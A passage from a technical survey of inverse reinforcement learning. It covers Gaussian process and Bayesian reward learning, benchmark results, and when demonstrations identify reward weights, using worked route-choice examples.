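|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 4 | 1.19 | 0.39 | 35% | 33% |
| toll | 2 | −0.29 | 0.18 | 29% | 33% |
| hill | 0 | −1.25 | −0.42 | 16% | 17% |
| both | 2 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 21% | 17% |

The last column comes from a linear reward whose two weights have a Gaussian prior of variance 1. It gives the hill route and the route with both features the same share, although the driver never took the hill route and took the one with both features twice. The Gaussian process gives the route with both features a higher reward than the hill route. Its interaction, plain + both − toll − hill, is 0.48. With a linear reward, the interaction is always 0, because each weight appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

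Eight trips are weak evidence against a prior this strong, so the model still predicts that 16 percent of trips will go over the hill without a toll. With ten times as many trips in the same proportions, the interaction grows to 1.90 and that share falls to 5 percent. Under the linear reward, the share would still be 13 percent.

The same fit predicts rewards for routes that the driver has never seen. A route with a half-price toll, whose features are (0.5, 0), gets 0.31, between the rewards of plain and toll. Predictions far from the data are less sensible. If the second feature counts hills, a route over five hills gets a reward of almost exactly zero, the prior mean, which is higher than the reward of the route over one hill. The linear reward for the five-hill route is −3.4. A Gaussian process with this kernel can learn almost any shape where it has data, but it doesn't continue a trend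 beyond the data.

### Still a linear model, in kernel features

The reward that GPIRL learns has the form

r(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where c = K⁻¹u.

This is a weighted sum whose features are the similarities k(x, xᵢ) between a state x and each inducing point xᵢ, and whose weights are c. In the four-route example, c equals n − 8p, so each route's weight is its surplus of observed trips.

The earlier results about linear rewards therefore still hold for a fixed kernel, with kernel features in place of φ. A policy that matches the expert's kernel feature expectations earns as much as the expert under every reward of this form. If the outcome of each action is certain, the average kernel features are also sufficient statistics for the reward. For the four routes, there are four averages instead of two. Since K is invertible, we can recover the share of trips on each route from these averages,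 so they preserve the driver's habit of combining hills with tolls.

As with the toll × hill feature, no finite rewards exactly match all of this driver's averages. Here the Gaussian process prior keeps the rewards finite.

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) start from this view in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*. They take the reward from the space of functions that weighted sums of kernel values can approximate, and look for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's kernel feature expectations. They tested the method on a simulated traffic game in which the drivers' preferences reverse between states. The recovered policy had less than a tenth of the error of one recovered using a linear reward with a similar number of parameters. Alkır and colleagues extend kernel rewards to tasks where the goal is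 to maximize the average reward per step.

Suppose we choose the linear kernel k(x, y) = x·y. Every function drawn from the process is then w·x for some w, and the prior on the function is the same as giving each weight an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1. The quantity to maximise becomes

w·(total feature counts) − 8 ln Z(w) − ½‖w‖²,

which is maximum entropy with an L2 penalty. For the second driver, it gives a toll weight of 0 and a hill weight of −0.68, compared with −1.10 without the penalty. These weights produced the last column of the table. Maximum entropy with an L2 penalty is therefore GPIRL with one particular kernel, and what the Gaussian process adds depends entirely on choosing a different one.

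### Learning the kernel

GPIRL learns a separate ηⱼ for each feature, whereas fixing every ηⱼ at 1 would treat all features as equally important. If a feature does not affect the expert's choices, its ηⱼ can shrink towards zero, and states that differ only in that feature then get the same reward. A penalty of ln(ηⱼ + 1) on each feature encourages this shrinkage.

If nothing prevents it, the optimisation would also find a useless solution. Shrinking κ from 1 to 0.01 and dividing the rewards of all four routes by 10 leaves ½uᵀK⁻¹u unchanged but raises −½ ln|K| by 9.2. The log-likelihood falls by less than 2.8, because at worst the model treats all four routes as equally likely. Shrinking κ and the rewards further in the same way raises the total without limit, so the optimisation pushes every reward towards zero, which does not explain the driver's choices.

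To prevent this, Levine and colleagues add the prior term −½ tr(K⁻²), which is minus half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹. These entries become very large when one inducing point's reward almost determines another's, or when κ is very small. In the example, going from κ = 1 to κ = 0.01 lowers this term by more than 200,000, so the collapse no longer improves the objective. They also treat the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, which adds 0.01 to the squared difference in each feature between any two of them. Without the noise, two points that differ only in irrelevant features would have identical rows in K, so K would have no inverse.

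The standard kernel favours rewards that change smoothly everywhere, but many natural rewards are flat apart from a sharp step, such as a penalty that starts two car lengths from a police car. A warped kernel handles these by first passing each feature through an S-shaped curve, whose centre and width are also learned. The curve stretches distances near its centre and compresses them elsewhere, so the reward can change quickly in one region and hardly at all in others.

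The warped kernel makes the optimisation harder. Once its curve becomes steep, moving the centre barely changes the objective, so a centre that is still in the wrong place tends to stay there. GPIRL can get stuck in local optima whenever it learns the hyperparameters, but with the warped kernel it needed several random restarts to find a good solution reliably.

Computing time limits the number of inducing points, m. Every step builds K, which takes time proportional to the number of features times m², and inverts it, which takes time proportional to m³. With an inducing point for each of Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments, K would have 90 billion entries. Levine and colleagues therefore use only the states on the demonstrated paths and a random selection of others as inducing points. The time needed to fill in the rewards grows only linearly with the number of states. In principle a few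 inducing points can be enough, since two well-placed ones can represent a reward with two constant regions.

Each step also requires solving the MDP again. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, avoid this by placing the Gaussian process on f(s) = r(s) + γV*(s), where V* is the optimal value. One pass over the actions then gives the reward:

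r(s) = f(s) − γ maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) f(s′).

Every choice of f corresponds to a reward and its exact optimal values, so the optimal values don't have to be solved for separately. But the kernel now makes f smooth, and f depends on the layout of the map as well as on the reward. Two states with the same features can have very different values if only one of them is close to the goal, so the prior no longer makes similar states likely to have similar rewards.

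### Objectworld and the police car

Levine and colleagues designed objectworld, a test that later papers have used widely. It is a grid, usually 32 by 32, with scattered objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. A cell's reward is positive if it is within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2, negative if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. The other colours are distractors. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 30 percent of its actions fail and move it at random.

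The features are either the distances to the nearest object of each colour or a set of yes-or-no indicators such as "outer colour 1 is within three cells". Even with the right indicators, no linear reward matches the true one. Suppose the positive reward is 1 and the negative reward is −2. Weights of −2 on being near colour 1 and +3 on being near colour 2 give the correct reward to cells near both colours and to cells near colour 1 alone. But they give 3 to cells near colour 2 alone, where the true reward is 0, so the learner goes to the wrong cells.

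Levine and colleagues scored each learned reward by its expected value difference, which is the value lost under the true reward by following the policy that is optimal under the learned one. They measured it on the training grid and on four new grids with the objects in different places. They repeated each test eight times, with between 4 and 128 demonstrated paths of eight steps each. With 16 or more paths, the rewards that GPIRL learned performed as well as the true reward. With 32 paths, they continued to do so as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, where there are 768 indicators.

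Lee, Choi and Oh (2016) ran a similar test with two colours in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*. The table shows the average loss they reported over eight runs.

| Method | 10 paths | 40 paths | 160 paths | 640 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Maximum entropy | 18.33 | 15.68 | 13.79 | 13.70 |
| Maximum margin planning | 33.72 | 33.15 | 32.57 | 32.63 |
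| Apprenticeship learning | 32.20 | 34.16 | 31.17 | 33.18 |

With 64 times as many paths, GPIRL's loss falls by almost 90%, while maximum entropy's falls by a quarter and the other two hardly change, so a shortage of data is not their problem.

The closest competitor in the 2011 tests was FIRL, which Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) had presented in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. FIRL builds new features from logical combinations of the given ones and discards those that don't help. In a highway simulator, it predicted 77 percent of the actions of a driver who obeyed a set of rules, compared with 73 percent for maximum margin planning and 61 percent for apprenticeship learning. The methods differed more in average speed. The driver averaged 2.41 and FIRL 2.31, while the other two averaged about 1.06 because they learned to drive at the lowest speed. One version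 of MMPBoost matched the driver's average speed exactly but sped in the right lane, which the driver never did, so here too a matching average is weak evidence that a method has learned the driver's behavior.

FIRL needs yes-or-no features and assumes the expert is optimal. In objectworld, the demonstrations came from a noisy expert, and FIRL learned an overly complicated reward under which the expert's mistakes were optimal. GPIRL's likelihood allows for mistakes, so GPIRL doesn't have to fit the reward to them. The comparison favoured GPIRL because the simulated expert made mistakes in exactly the way GPIRL's likelihood assumes.

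The highway experiments of 2011 are a better test because they included human drivers. The task was to drive as fast as possible on a three-lane road, at up to four times the speed of traffic, without exceeding twice that speed within two car lengths of a police vehicle. This reward is nonlinear because the value of high speed depends on whether police are nearby. On the training road, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods when the features were yes-or-no indicators, but on new roads it was much better. The other methods had learned rewards that produced reasonable driving on the training road without matching the true reward. GPIRL did about as well with up to 16 human demonstrations as with simulated ones, which suggests that its model of mistakes describes human mistakes fairly well.

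Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. They expect maximum entropy to do about as well as the Gaussian process method if the designer already has features in which the reward is linear, but they add that designers can rarely be sure of this in practice.

### Different evidence and deeper kernels

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) replace the maximum entropy likelihood with comparisons between actions. For each state, they draw a preference graph with the actions that the expert took in the top layer and all the others in the bottom layer. An arrow from a top action to a bottom one means that its return Q should be higher. The probability of the arrow is

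Φ( (Q(s, top) − Q(s, bottom)) / (√2 s₀) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s₀ is the size of the noise. Links within the top layer push the returns of the chosen actions towards each other.

They compute returns by assuming that the agent follows the observed actions from then on, so Q is linear in the rewards. Finding the best rewards for a given kernel is then a convex problem, so any local optimum is global, and it doesn't require solving any MDPs. As in the four-route example, the best rewards equal the kernel matrix times the gradient of the log-likelihood.

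But this kind of graph records which actions the expert took, not how often. For the second driver, the routes plain, toll and both would all be in the top layer, and the model would pull their rewards closer together even though the driver took the plain route twice as often as either of the others. Qiao and Beling compared their method with Ng and Russell's linear one on small grids. Their method reached the teacher's goal more often, especially with few observations. It also learned to drive an underpowered car out of a valley after seeing the teacher's actions in only half of the states.

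Robots with continuous positions and speeds have too many states for soft value iteration. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, look only at the reward near the demonstrated path. Let g be the gradient of the path's total reward with respect to the actions and H the matrix of second derivatives. Replacing the reward around the path with a quadratic turns the maximum entropy distribution into a Gaussian, and the log-likelihood of d-dimensional actions becomes

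½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| − (d/2) ln 2π.

The first term is highest when g is zero, meaning no small change to the actions would increase the reward. The second is higher when the reward drops more sharply on either side. The learned reward therefore puts each demonstration near the top of a steep peak, but there may be higher peaks elsewhere. This lets the method learn from a driver who takes every corner perfectly on a badly chosen route, which would mislead the other methods. However, it can't use the information in a well-chosen route, and it needs smooth features and actions whose outcomes are certain.

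The reward can be linear or a Gaussian process, so the two can be compared directly. On a simulated robot arm, the true reward depended on the hand's position, with one peak and four pits. Given only the hand's coordinates, the Gaussian process learned the reward and the linear version failed. In a navigation task with a similar reward and 25 bump-shaped features that could reproduce it, both versions succeeded, but the linear one needed fewer demonstrations. This supports the 2011 caveat that a more flexible reward model needs more data when the designer already has the right features.

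Levine and Koltun also learned three human driving styles from sixteen 13-second examples. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with the human's 158.2. The learned tailgater was less accurate, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with the human's 115.3, though it spent most of its time close behind other cars.

A smooth kernel can also be the wrong assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) uses a test called binary world, a grid in which every cell is red or blue. A cell's features are the colours of the nine cells in its neighbourhood, and its reward is +1 if four of them are blue, −1 if five are, and 0 otherwise. Two neighbourhoods that differ in one colour can therefore have opposite rewards, while two with four blue cells each have the same reward but can differ in eight colours. With κ and every η equal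 to 1, the kernel gives the first pair a covariance of 0.61 and the second pair 0.02, although the second pair should have the higher covariance because its rewards are equal.

GPIRL performed satisfactorily on the grid it was trained on, but much worse on new ones. Jin and colleagues add another layer, so that one set of Gaussian processes maps the nine colours to new features and another Gaussian process maps these features to the reward. Both layers learn together from the demonstrations. Neighbourhoods with the same reward clustered together in the learned features, and the deep version did significantly better than GPIRL on new grids.

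Lee and colleagues keep the single layer but add demonstrations of what not to do. A good driver never heads for the edge of the road, so the demonstrations contain little about how bad it is. Each demonstrator gets a proficiency l between −1 and +1, and the kernel between two demonstrators' rewards is multiplied by

cos(π|l₁ − l₂|/2).

This factor is −1 for an expert (+1) and a fully negative demonstrator (−1), so whatever one likes, the other dislikes equally. It is 0 for an expert and a demonstrator with proficiency 0, so that demonstrator provides no information about the expert. With 160 paths, 30 percent of them negative, the average loss was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for GPIRL with 320 positive paths.

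The advantage over GPIRL is not consistent. With ten paths, half of them negative, the method's loss was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for GPIRL, and with 640 paths the two methods performed about equally. The negative demonstrations came from a simulated agent that tried to minimize its reward. Ordinary failures are different, because a driver who ends up in a ditch may have done everything else well.

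### One reward or a whole posterior?

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, but GPIRL returns a single function. It finds the most probable u and hyperparameters, fills in the rest of the function with the mean, and discards the variance. For the second driver, the most probable interaction after eight trips is 0.48, but GPIRL gives no measure of how uncertain this is. If we approximate the posterior by a Gaussian around this peak, the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.69, only slightly below the 0.79 before the first trip, and there is about a one in four chance that it is negative. With 80 trips, it is 1.90 with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the pattern is very unlikely to be an accident.

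Levine and colleagues suggested two uses for the variance. A cautious policy could avoid states whose reward is uncertain, and an interactive system could ask the expert for demonstrations there. Both need a posterior over rewards, which is the aim of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a prior P(r) and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | r) P(r).

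Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach in 2007, using the action-based model as the likelihood. The posterior has no simple formula, so they sampled from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes a random walk through the possible rewards and spends more time where the posterior is higher. If many different rewards fit the demonstrations, the rewards it visits are widely spread.

Evaluating the likelihood at each step requires solving an MDP, possibly thousands of times in total. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, which does a random walk over the values Q* instead of over rewards. As in Li and Burdick's method, the reward can be computed from the values in one step, whereas computing the values from the reward requires solving the full MDP. The random walk still becomes slow when there are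 many unknowns.

Variational inference is faster. It approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, adjusting the distribution's parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) does this with a Gaussian process prior over the reward, in a method called AVRIL. AVRIL learns a distribution over rewards and a single estimate of Q, and penalizes inconsistency between them.

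Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the single estimate of Q makes AVRIL overconfident, since each reward in the posterior should have its own values. Their method, QVIRL, puts the distribution on Q. A neural network gives the mean and variance of Q for every state and action, and a kernel on the network's internal features gives the covariances. In continuous tasks, this makes Q a Gaussian process. The reward follows from

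r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, including one more action in the maximum at each step.

They checked the result on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. The 90 percent intervals of a well-calibrated posterior should contain the true reward in about 90 percent of states.

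| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. QVIRL's intervals are as reliable as those of the much slower ValueWalk, and its policy is only slightly worse.

Bajgar and colleagues also tried the cautious policy, by maximising the average return over the worst 10 percent of rewards in the posterior. For QVIRL, this average rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while the true return fell from 70.8 to 66.9. They conclude that the method captures the extremes of the posterior less well than its centre. The same experiment still shows the potential value of caution. Averaged over ValueWalk's posterior, the policy that is optimal under the true reward scored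 only 64, against 106 for QVIRL's policy. The truly optimal policy goes through states that no demonstration covered and that, given the data, might have been harmful.

Asking for more demonstrations worked better. When each algorithm could choose where new demonstrations started, QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk on the grids, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, choosing starting points by their uncertainty worked much better than choosing them at random. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen pixels, with 20 demonstrations of each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that returns a single estimate.

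Recent work also applies posterior inference to other unknowns. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) models an unknown safety constraint as a Gaussian process and samples from the posterior, whereas an earlier method used only the posterior mean. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards that depend on what happened earlier. No function of the current state's features can represent such rewards, whichever kernel is used. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) takes pooled demonstrations from people with different preferences, like the two drivers who share a car, and infers how many distinct rewards there are and what each one is.

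## When do demonstrations determine the reward weights?

More trips usually narrow a posterior over rewards, but no number of trips can separate rewards that produce exactly the same behaviour. To find these rewards, suppose that the model of the expert is right and the data are unlimited, so that we know the expert's policy π(a | s) exactly. We then ask which rewards lead to that policy.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

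Potential shaping adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where the potential h can be any function of the state. Over a whole path, the additions come to

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀),

because each later value of h appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The return of every path from s₀ changes by the same amount, so an optimal expert behaves as before. So does a maximum entropy expert, because the causal entropy of a policy doesn't depend on the reward, and return plus entropy also changes by −h(s₀) for every policy. If outcomes are random and the reward depends only on s and a, the average of h(s′) takes the place of h(s′).

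Multiplying the reward by a positive number changes a maximum entropy expert's behaviour but not an optimal expert's. If our driver's hill weight of −ln 3 doubles, the share of trips over the hill falls from 25 to 10 percent, while an optimal driver avoids the hill in both cases. A maximum entropy expert's demonstrations can therefore determine the scale of the reward, but only if the weight on the entropy bonus is known, because doubling both the reward and that weight leaves the behaviour unchanged.

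| Change to the reward | Optimal expert | Maximum entropy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Add potential shaping | same behaviour | same behaviour |
| Double every reward | same behaviour | different behaviour |
| Make a bad action worse | same behaviour | different behaviour |

The last row matters most in practice. An optimal driver who always takes the plain route could have the weights (−1, −5) or (−5, −1) for tolls and hills. If the plain route closed, a driver with the first weights would choose a toll over a hill, and a driver with the second would choose the hill. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that in any MDP with more than one state or more than two actions, two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. The behaviour of a maximum causal entropy expert, or of an expert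 who follows the action-based model, does reveal the ranking of all policies in the MDP where we observe it.

### Advantages without rewards

In the maximum causal entropy model, ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). This difference is the advantage of action a, so the policy reveals the advantage of every action. Writing out Q and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

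We know everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be any function at all. Pick an arbitrary function v, put it in place of V, and let the formula define r. Then

r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = ln π(a | s) + v(s).

The probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1 over actions, so the exponentials of the right-hand side sum to exp(v(s)), and a step of soft value iteration gives v(s) again. When γ is below 1, the step is a contraction and has only one fixed point, so v is the soft value function of r. The policy for r is then exp(ln π(a | s) + v(s) − v(s)), which equals π(a | s).

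Two rewards that explain the same policy can therefore differ only through their choice of v. If the choices are v₁ and v₂, the rewards differ by potential shaping with h = v₂ − v₁. In an MDP with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries. The policy gives 300 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the other 100 are the values of v, which can be chosen freely.

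Because these values are free, we cannot tell whether an action is attractive in itself or because of what follows. Suppose a driver at a junction takes the main road on 75 percent of trips and the lane on 25 percent. The main road's advantage is then larger than the lane's by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The main road may be more pleasant, or it may lead somewhere better, and both explanations fit the policy equally well.

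### How a linear reward narrows the ambiguity

Most potentials do not produce a shaping term of the form w·φ(s, a), so a linear reward rules most of them out. On a road map with certain outcomes and γ = 1, the condition that remains is easy to derive. The maximum entropy model gives

p(τ)/p(τ′) = exp(w·[f(τ) − f(τ′)])

for any two routes with the same start and destination. Unlimited trips reveal all of these ratios and nothing else about w. Adding a vector d to the weights leaves the ratios unchanged if and only if d·f(τ) is the same for every route. The trips therefore determine the weights exactly when no nonzero combination of features has the same total on every feasible path. If the trips have several starts and destinations, the total may differ from one pair of endpoints to another, but it must be constant within each pair for the ambiguity to remain.

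A designer can check this condition before collecting any data. For each pair of endpoints, the designer subtracts the feature counts of one route from those of every other route, then stacks the differences in a matrix. The weights are recoverable if the rank of the matrix equals the number of features, k. For a single pair, this means the polytope of attainable feature expectations has k dimensions.

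When outcomes are random, demonstrations determine the weights exactly when no nonzero combination of features has the same expected total under every policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state this condition using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the quantity that the learner minimises. Two weight vectors give the same behaviour if and only if the Hessian multiplied by their difference is zero. They show that the differences that give zero are the same at every weight vector w, so whether we can recover the weights doesn't depend on what the expert prefers. When outcomes are deterministic, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the feature counts, and a combination with the same total on every path has zero variance.

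### The free road and the ferry

Suppose the designer of the four-route example adds a feature "free road", which equals 1 minus toll. It looks harmless, but toll and free road now add up to 1 on every route:

| Route | Toll | Hill | Free road | Toll + free road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| toll | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hill | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the same number to the toll weight and the free-road weight raises the return of every route equally, so the trips determine only the difference between the two weights. For the driver with eight mixed trips, the difference is 0 and the hill weight is still −1.10. Any equal pair of toll and free-road weights, such as (0, 0) or (5, 5), fits these trips equally well.

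Suppose a ferry opens that has no toll, no free road and no hill. Its return is 0 under both sets of weights. The plain route has a return of 0 under the first set and 5 under the second, so the odds of taking the plain route rather than the ferry are e⁵ ≈ 148 times as high under the second. The predicted share of trips by ferry is 27 percent with weights of (0, 0), 0.25 percent with (5, 5) and 98 percent with (−5, −5).

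A penalty on squared weights makes the answer unique, but the model's prediction about the ferry then depends on the penalty. Suppose the toll weight is 1 below the free-road weight. A small squared penalty gives toll and free-road weights of (−0.5, 0.5), which make the plain route 1.65 times as likely as the ferry. If the designer instead deletes the free-road feature, the toll weight is −1 and the plain route and the ferry are equally likely. An L1 penalty doesn't give a unique answer, since (−1, 0), (0, 1) and everything between them have the same total absolute size.

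The overlap can be harder to spot than with toll and free road. For example, if the features are "metres climbed" and "metres descended", the first minus the second equals the difference in altitude on any route between two places. Adding a number to the weight on climbing and subtracting it from the weight on descending therefore changes the reward of all those routes by the same amount. The shaping potential here is altitude. A cyclist who dislikes only climbing, with weights (−2, 0), behaves exactly like one with weights (−1, −1), and demonstrations between many different places don't help tell them apart.

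### Using the reward on a changed map

If the trips determine the weights and the reward is linear in the features, the same weights apply on any map. A reward known only up to shaping may fail when the map changes. Suppose the potential is 10 on a bridge and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Shaping then adds 9 for taking the road to the bridge and subtracts 10 for leaving the bridge. Discounted to the moment of taking the road, the two cancel, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If the road is rerouted to miss the bridge, the planner still gets the 9 but never loses the 10. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. With γ = 0.5, the same two terms sum to 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the road looks better than it is.

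Skalse and Abate prove a general version for rewards that can depend on s, a and s′. These rewards have a further ambiguity, because we can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. After any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, the rewards compatible with the expert include two that are at distance 1 from each other in the new MDP. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, if actions affect what happens next in at least one state.

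A tiny change can have such a large effect because the potential can be as large as we like. If the potential on the bridge is 10,000 and there is no discounting, a 1 percent chance of missing the bridge changes the expected reward by 100. These are worst cases, and a method that prefers small or simple rewards may avoid them, but the demonstrations do not rule them out.

### Two experts with the same reward

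A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can separate immediate from future reward. Suppose the earlier driver, who takes the main road on 75 percent of trips, has γ = 0.9, and the trip ends after one more stage. If the main road's advantage is an immediate reward of 1.10, a second driver with γ = 0.5 also takes it on 75 percent of trips. If the advantage comes entirely at the next stage, it must be worth 1.10/0.9 = 1.22 there. The second driver discounts this to 0.61 and takes the main road on about 65 percent of trips.

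Cao and colleagues generalise this to two maximum entropy experts who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the same r(s, a), so the two formulas must be equal:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = ln π₂(a | s) − ln π₁(a | s).

Each state-action pair gives one equation, and the unknowns are the two value functions. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes either policy, so the policies can at best determine the reward up to a constant.

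Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with 2|S| columns, and the two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank was 35, as required, in all 100 random MDPs with 18 states and 5 actions. On a grid of 100 cells, two experts were enough when their actions failed at different rates or when only their discount factors differed.

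These results require maximum entropy experts. Cao and colleagues contrast these results with Amin and Singh's earlier work on optimal experts, in which a learner that can observe the expert in suitably chosen environments recovers a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale. The discount factors must also be correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that with wrong discount factors, the set of rewards that reproduce the experts' policies may exclude the true reward or even be empty.

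### What even many experts cannot reveal

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can determine the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and of the rest of the state. For example, adding 100 to the reward on every rainy day changes no decision, because the agent can't affect whether it rains.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather remains outside the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the weaker question of whether every reward that fits the observed experts also produces the right policy in a particular new environment. They give another rank condition for this, which holds when observing an expert in the new environment would add no information. They tested it on a grid where random wind pushes the agent. The reward remained ambiguous however many experts they used, but the rewards recovered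 from four experts with different wind distributions gave the right policy for any other wind distribution.

Features can reduce the ambiguity further. In a model of corporate investment with 400 states, a firm chooses how much to invest, while its productivity varies regardless of that choice. The matrix for two firms would need a rank of 799 to determine an arbitrary reward, but its rank is 552. However, the true reward is linear in output, investment and the capital left after depreciation, with weights of 1, −1 and 1. With these three features, the corresponding matrix has its full rank of 803, and Rolland and colleagues recover the weights exactly.

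This recovery looks fragile. In their model, next year's capital k′ is the remaining capital plus investment, and this year's capital k is the remaining capital divided by the fraction that survives depreciation. The shaping term k − γk′ is therefore a weighted sum of the features. The two firms have productivity shocks of different sizes, but if they share a discount factor, this term changes neither firm's decisions. One combination of the weights should then be impossible to determine. The experiment probably gets full rank because it rounds capital to 20 levels.

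Even true full rank may be of little use if the equations are nearly redundant. Suppose the two drivers at the junction have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, so their preferences differ by only a hundredth of the next stage's value. Estimating one driver's share of main-road trips as 75.2 percent instead of 75 then changes the inferred value of the next stage by about 1. To allow for errors in the transition probabilities, Rolland and colleagues require the second smallest singular value of the matrix to be large enough compared with the error. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where the rank condition holds but the learned reward performs very poorly in a new environment, because the experts are only approximately optimal for the learned reward.

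### When is one expert enough?

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. If nothing follows the final action, the expert's choice there depends only on immediate rewards. Earlier choices depend on more of the future, so if the reward stays the same over time, choices at different times give different information about it. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case for maximum entropy experts when outcomes are certain. The demonstrations always determine the total reward of each path up to a constant. To recover the reward of each state-action pair, one then solves a system of linear equations, one per path, whose coefficients are the number of times the path uses each pair.

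Whether the system has a unique solution depends on the cycles in the map. Suppose a mouse must switch between two rooms at every step. Paths with the same start and length then don't differ in how often they visit each room, so we can't infer from them which room the mouse prefers. If the mouse can also stay where it is, different paths spend different amounts of time in each room. Kim and colleagues assume that every state-action pair is reachable from every other. They prove that, with a long enough deadline, the reward is then recoverable up to a constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the state unchanged is enough, so they advise neuroscientists to build mazes where the mouse can stand still. A trip that stops for good at its destination doesn't meet the reachability assumption.

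Cao and colleagues extend the result to random outcomes. It still holds if the map meets similar conditions and each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

They also study problems without a deadline, where the reward depends only on the state. Comparing two actions in the same state then cancels the immediate reward and leaves only the difference in future value. When outcomes are certain, this gives the difference in value between any two states that can be reached in one step from the same state. Such comparisons determine the whole reward up to a constant if and only if a chain of them connects every pair of states.

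### Returning every compatible reward

When the data leave several answers open, a method can return all of them. For an optimal expert, Junca and Leiva describe the set with linear conditions. In terms of rewards, r belongs to it if some function u satisfies

u(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that the expert takes. Junca and Leiva cite research in which the number of samples needed to estimate the set grows so quickly with the number of states that the approach is infeasible for large tasks.

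Requiring the reward to be linear in a set of features can shrink the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, sometimes too much. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) considers MDPs in which both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in the features. The return of an action is then also linear in its features, so a flat boundary in feature space must separate the expert's actions from the others. If no such boundary exists at any step, the zero reward is the only linear reward that fits.

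For a maximum entropy expert, the formula of Cao and colleagues describes every reward consistent with the expert's policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses this set of rewards as the solutions to a system of linear equations and selects one by favoring sparse or low-rank rewards.

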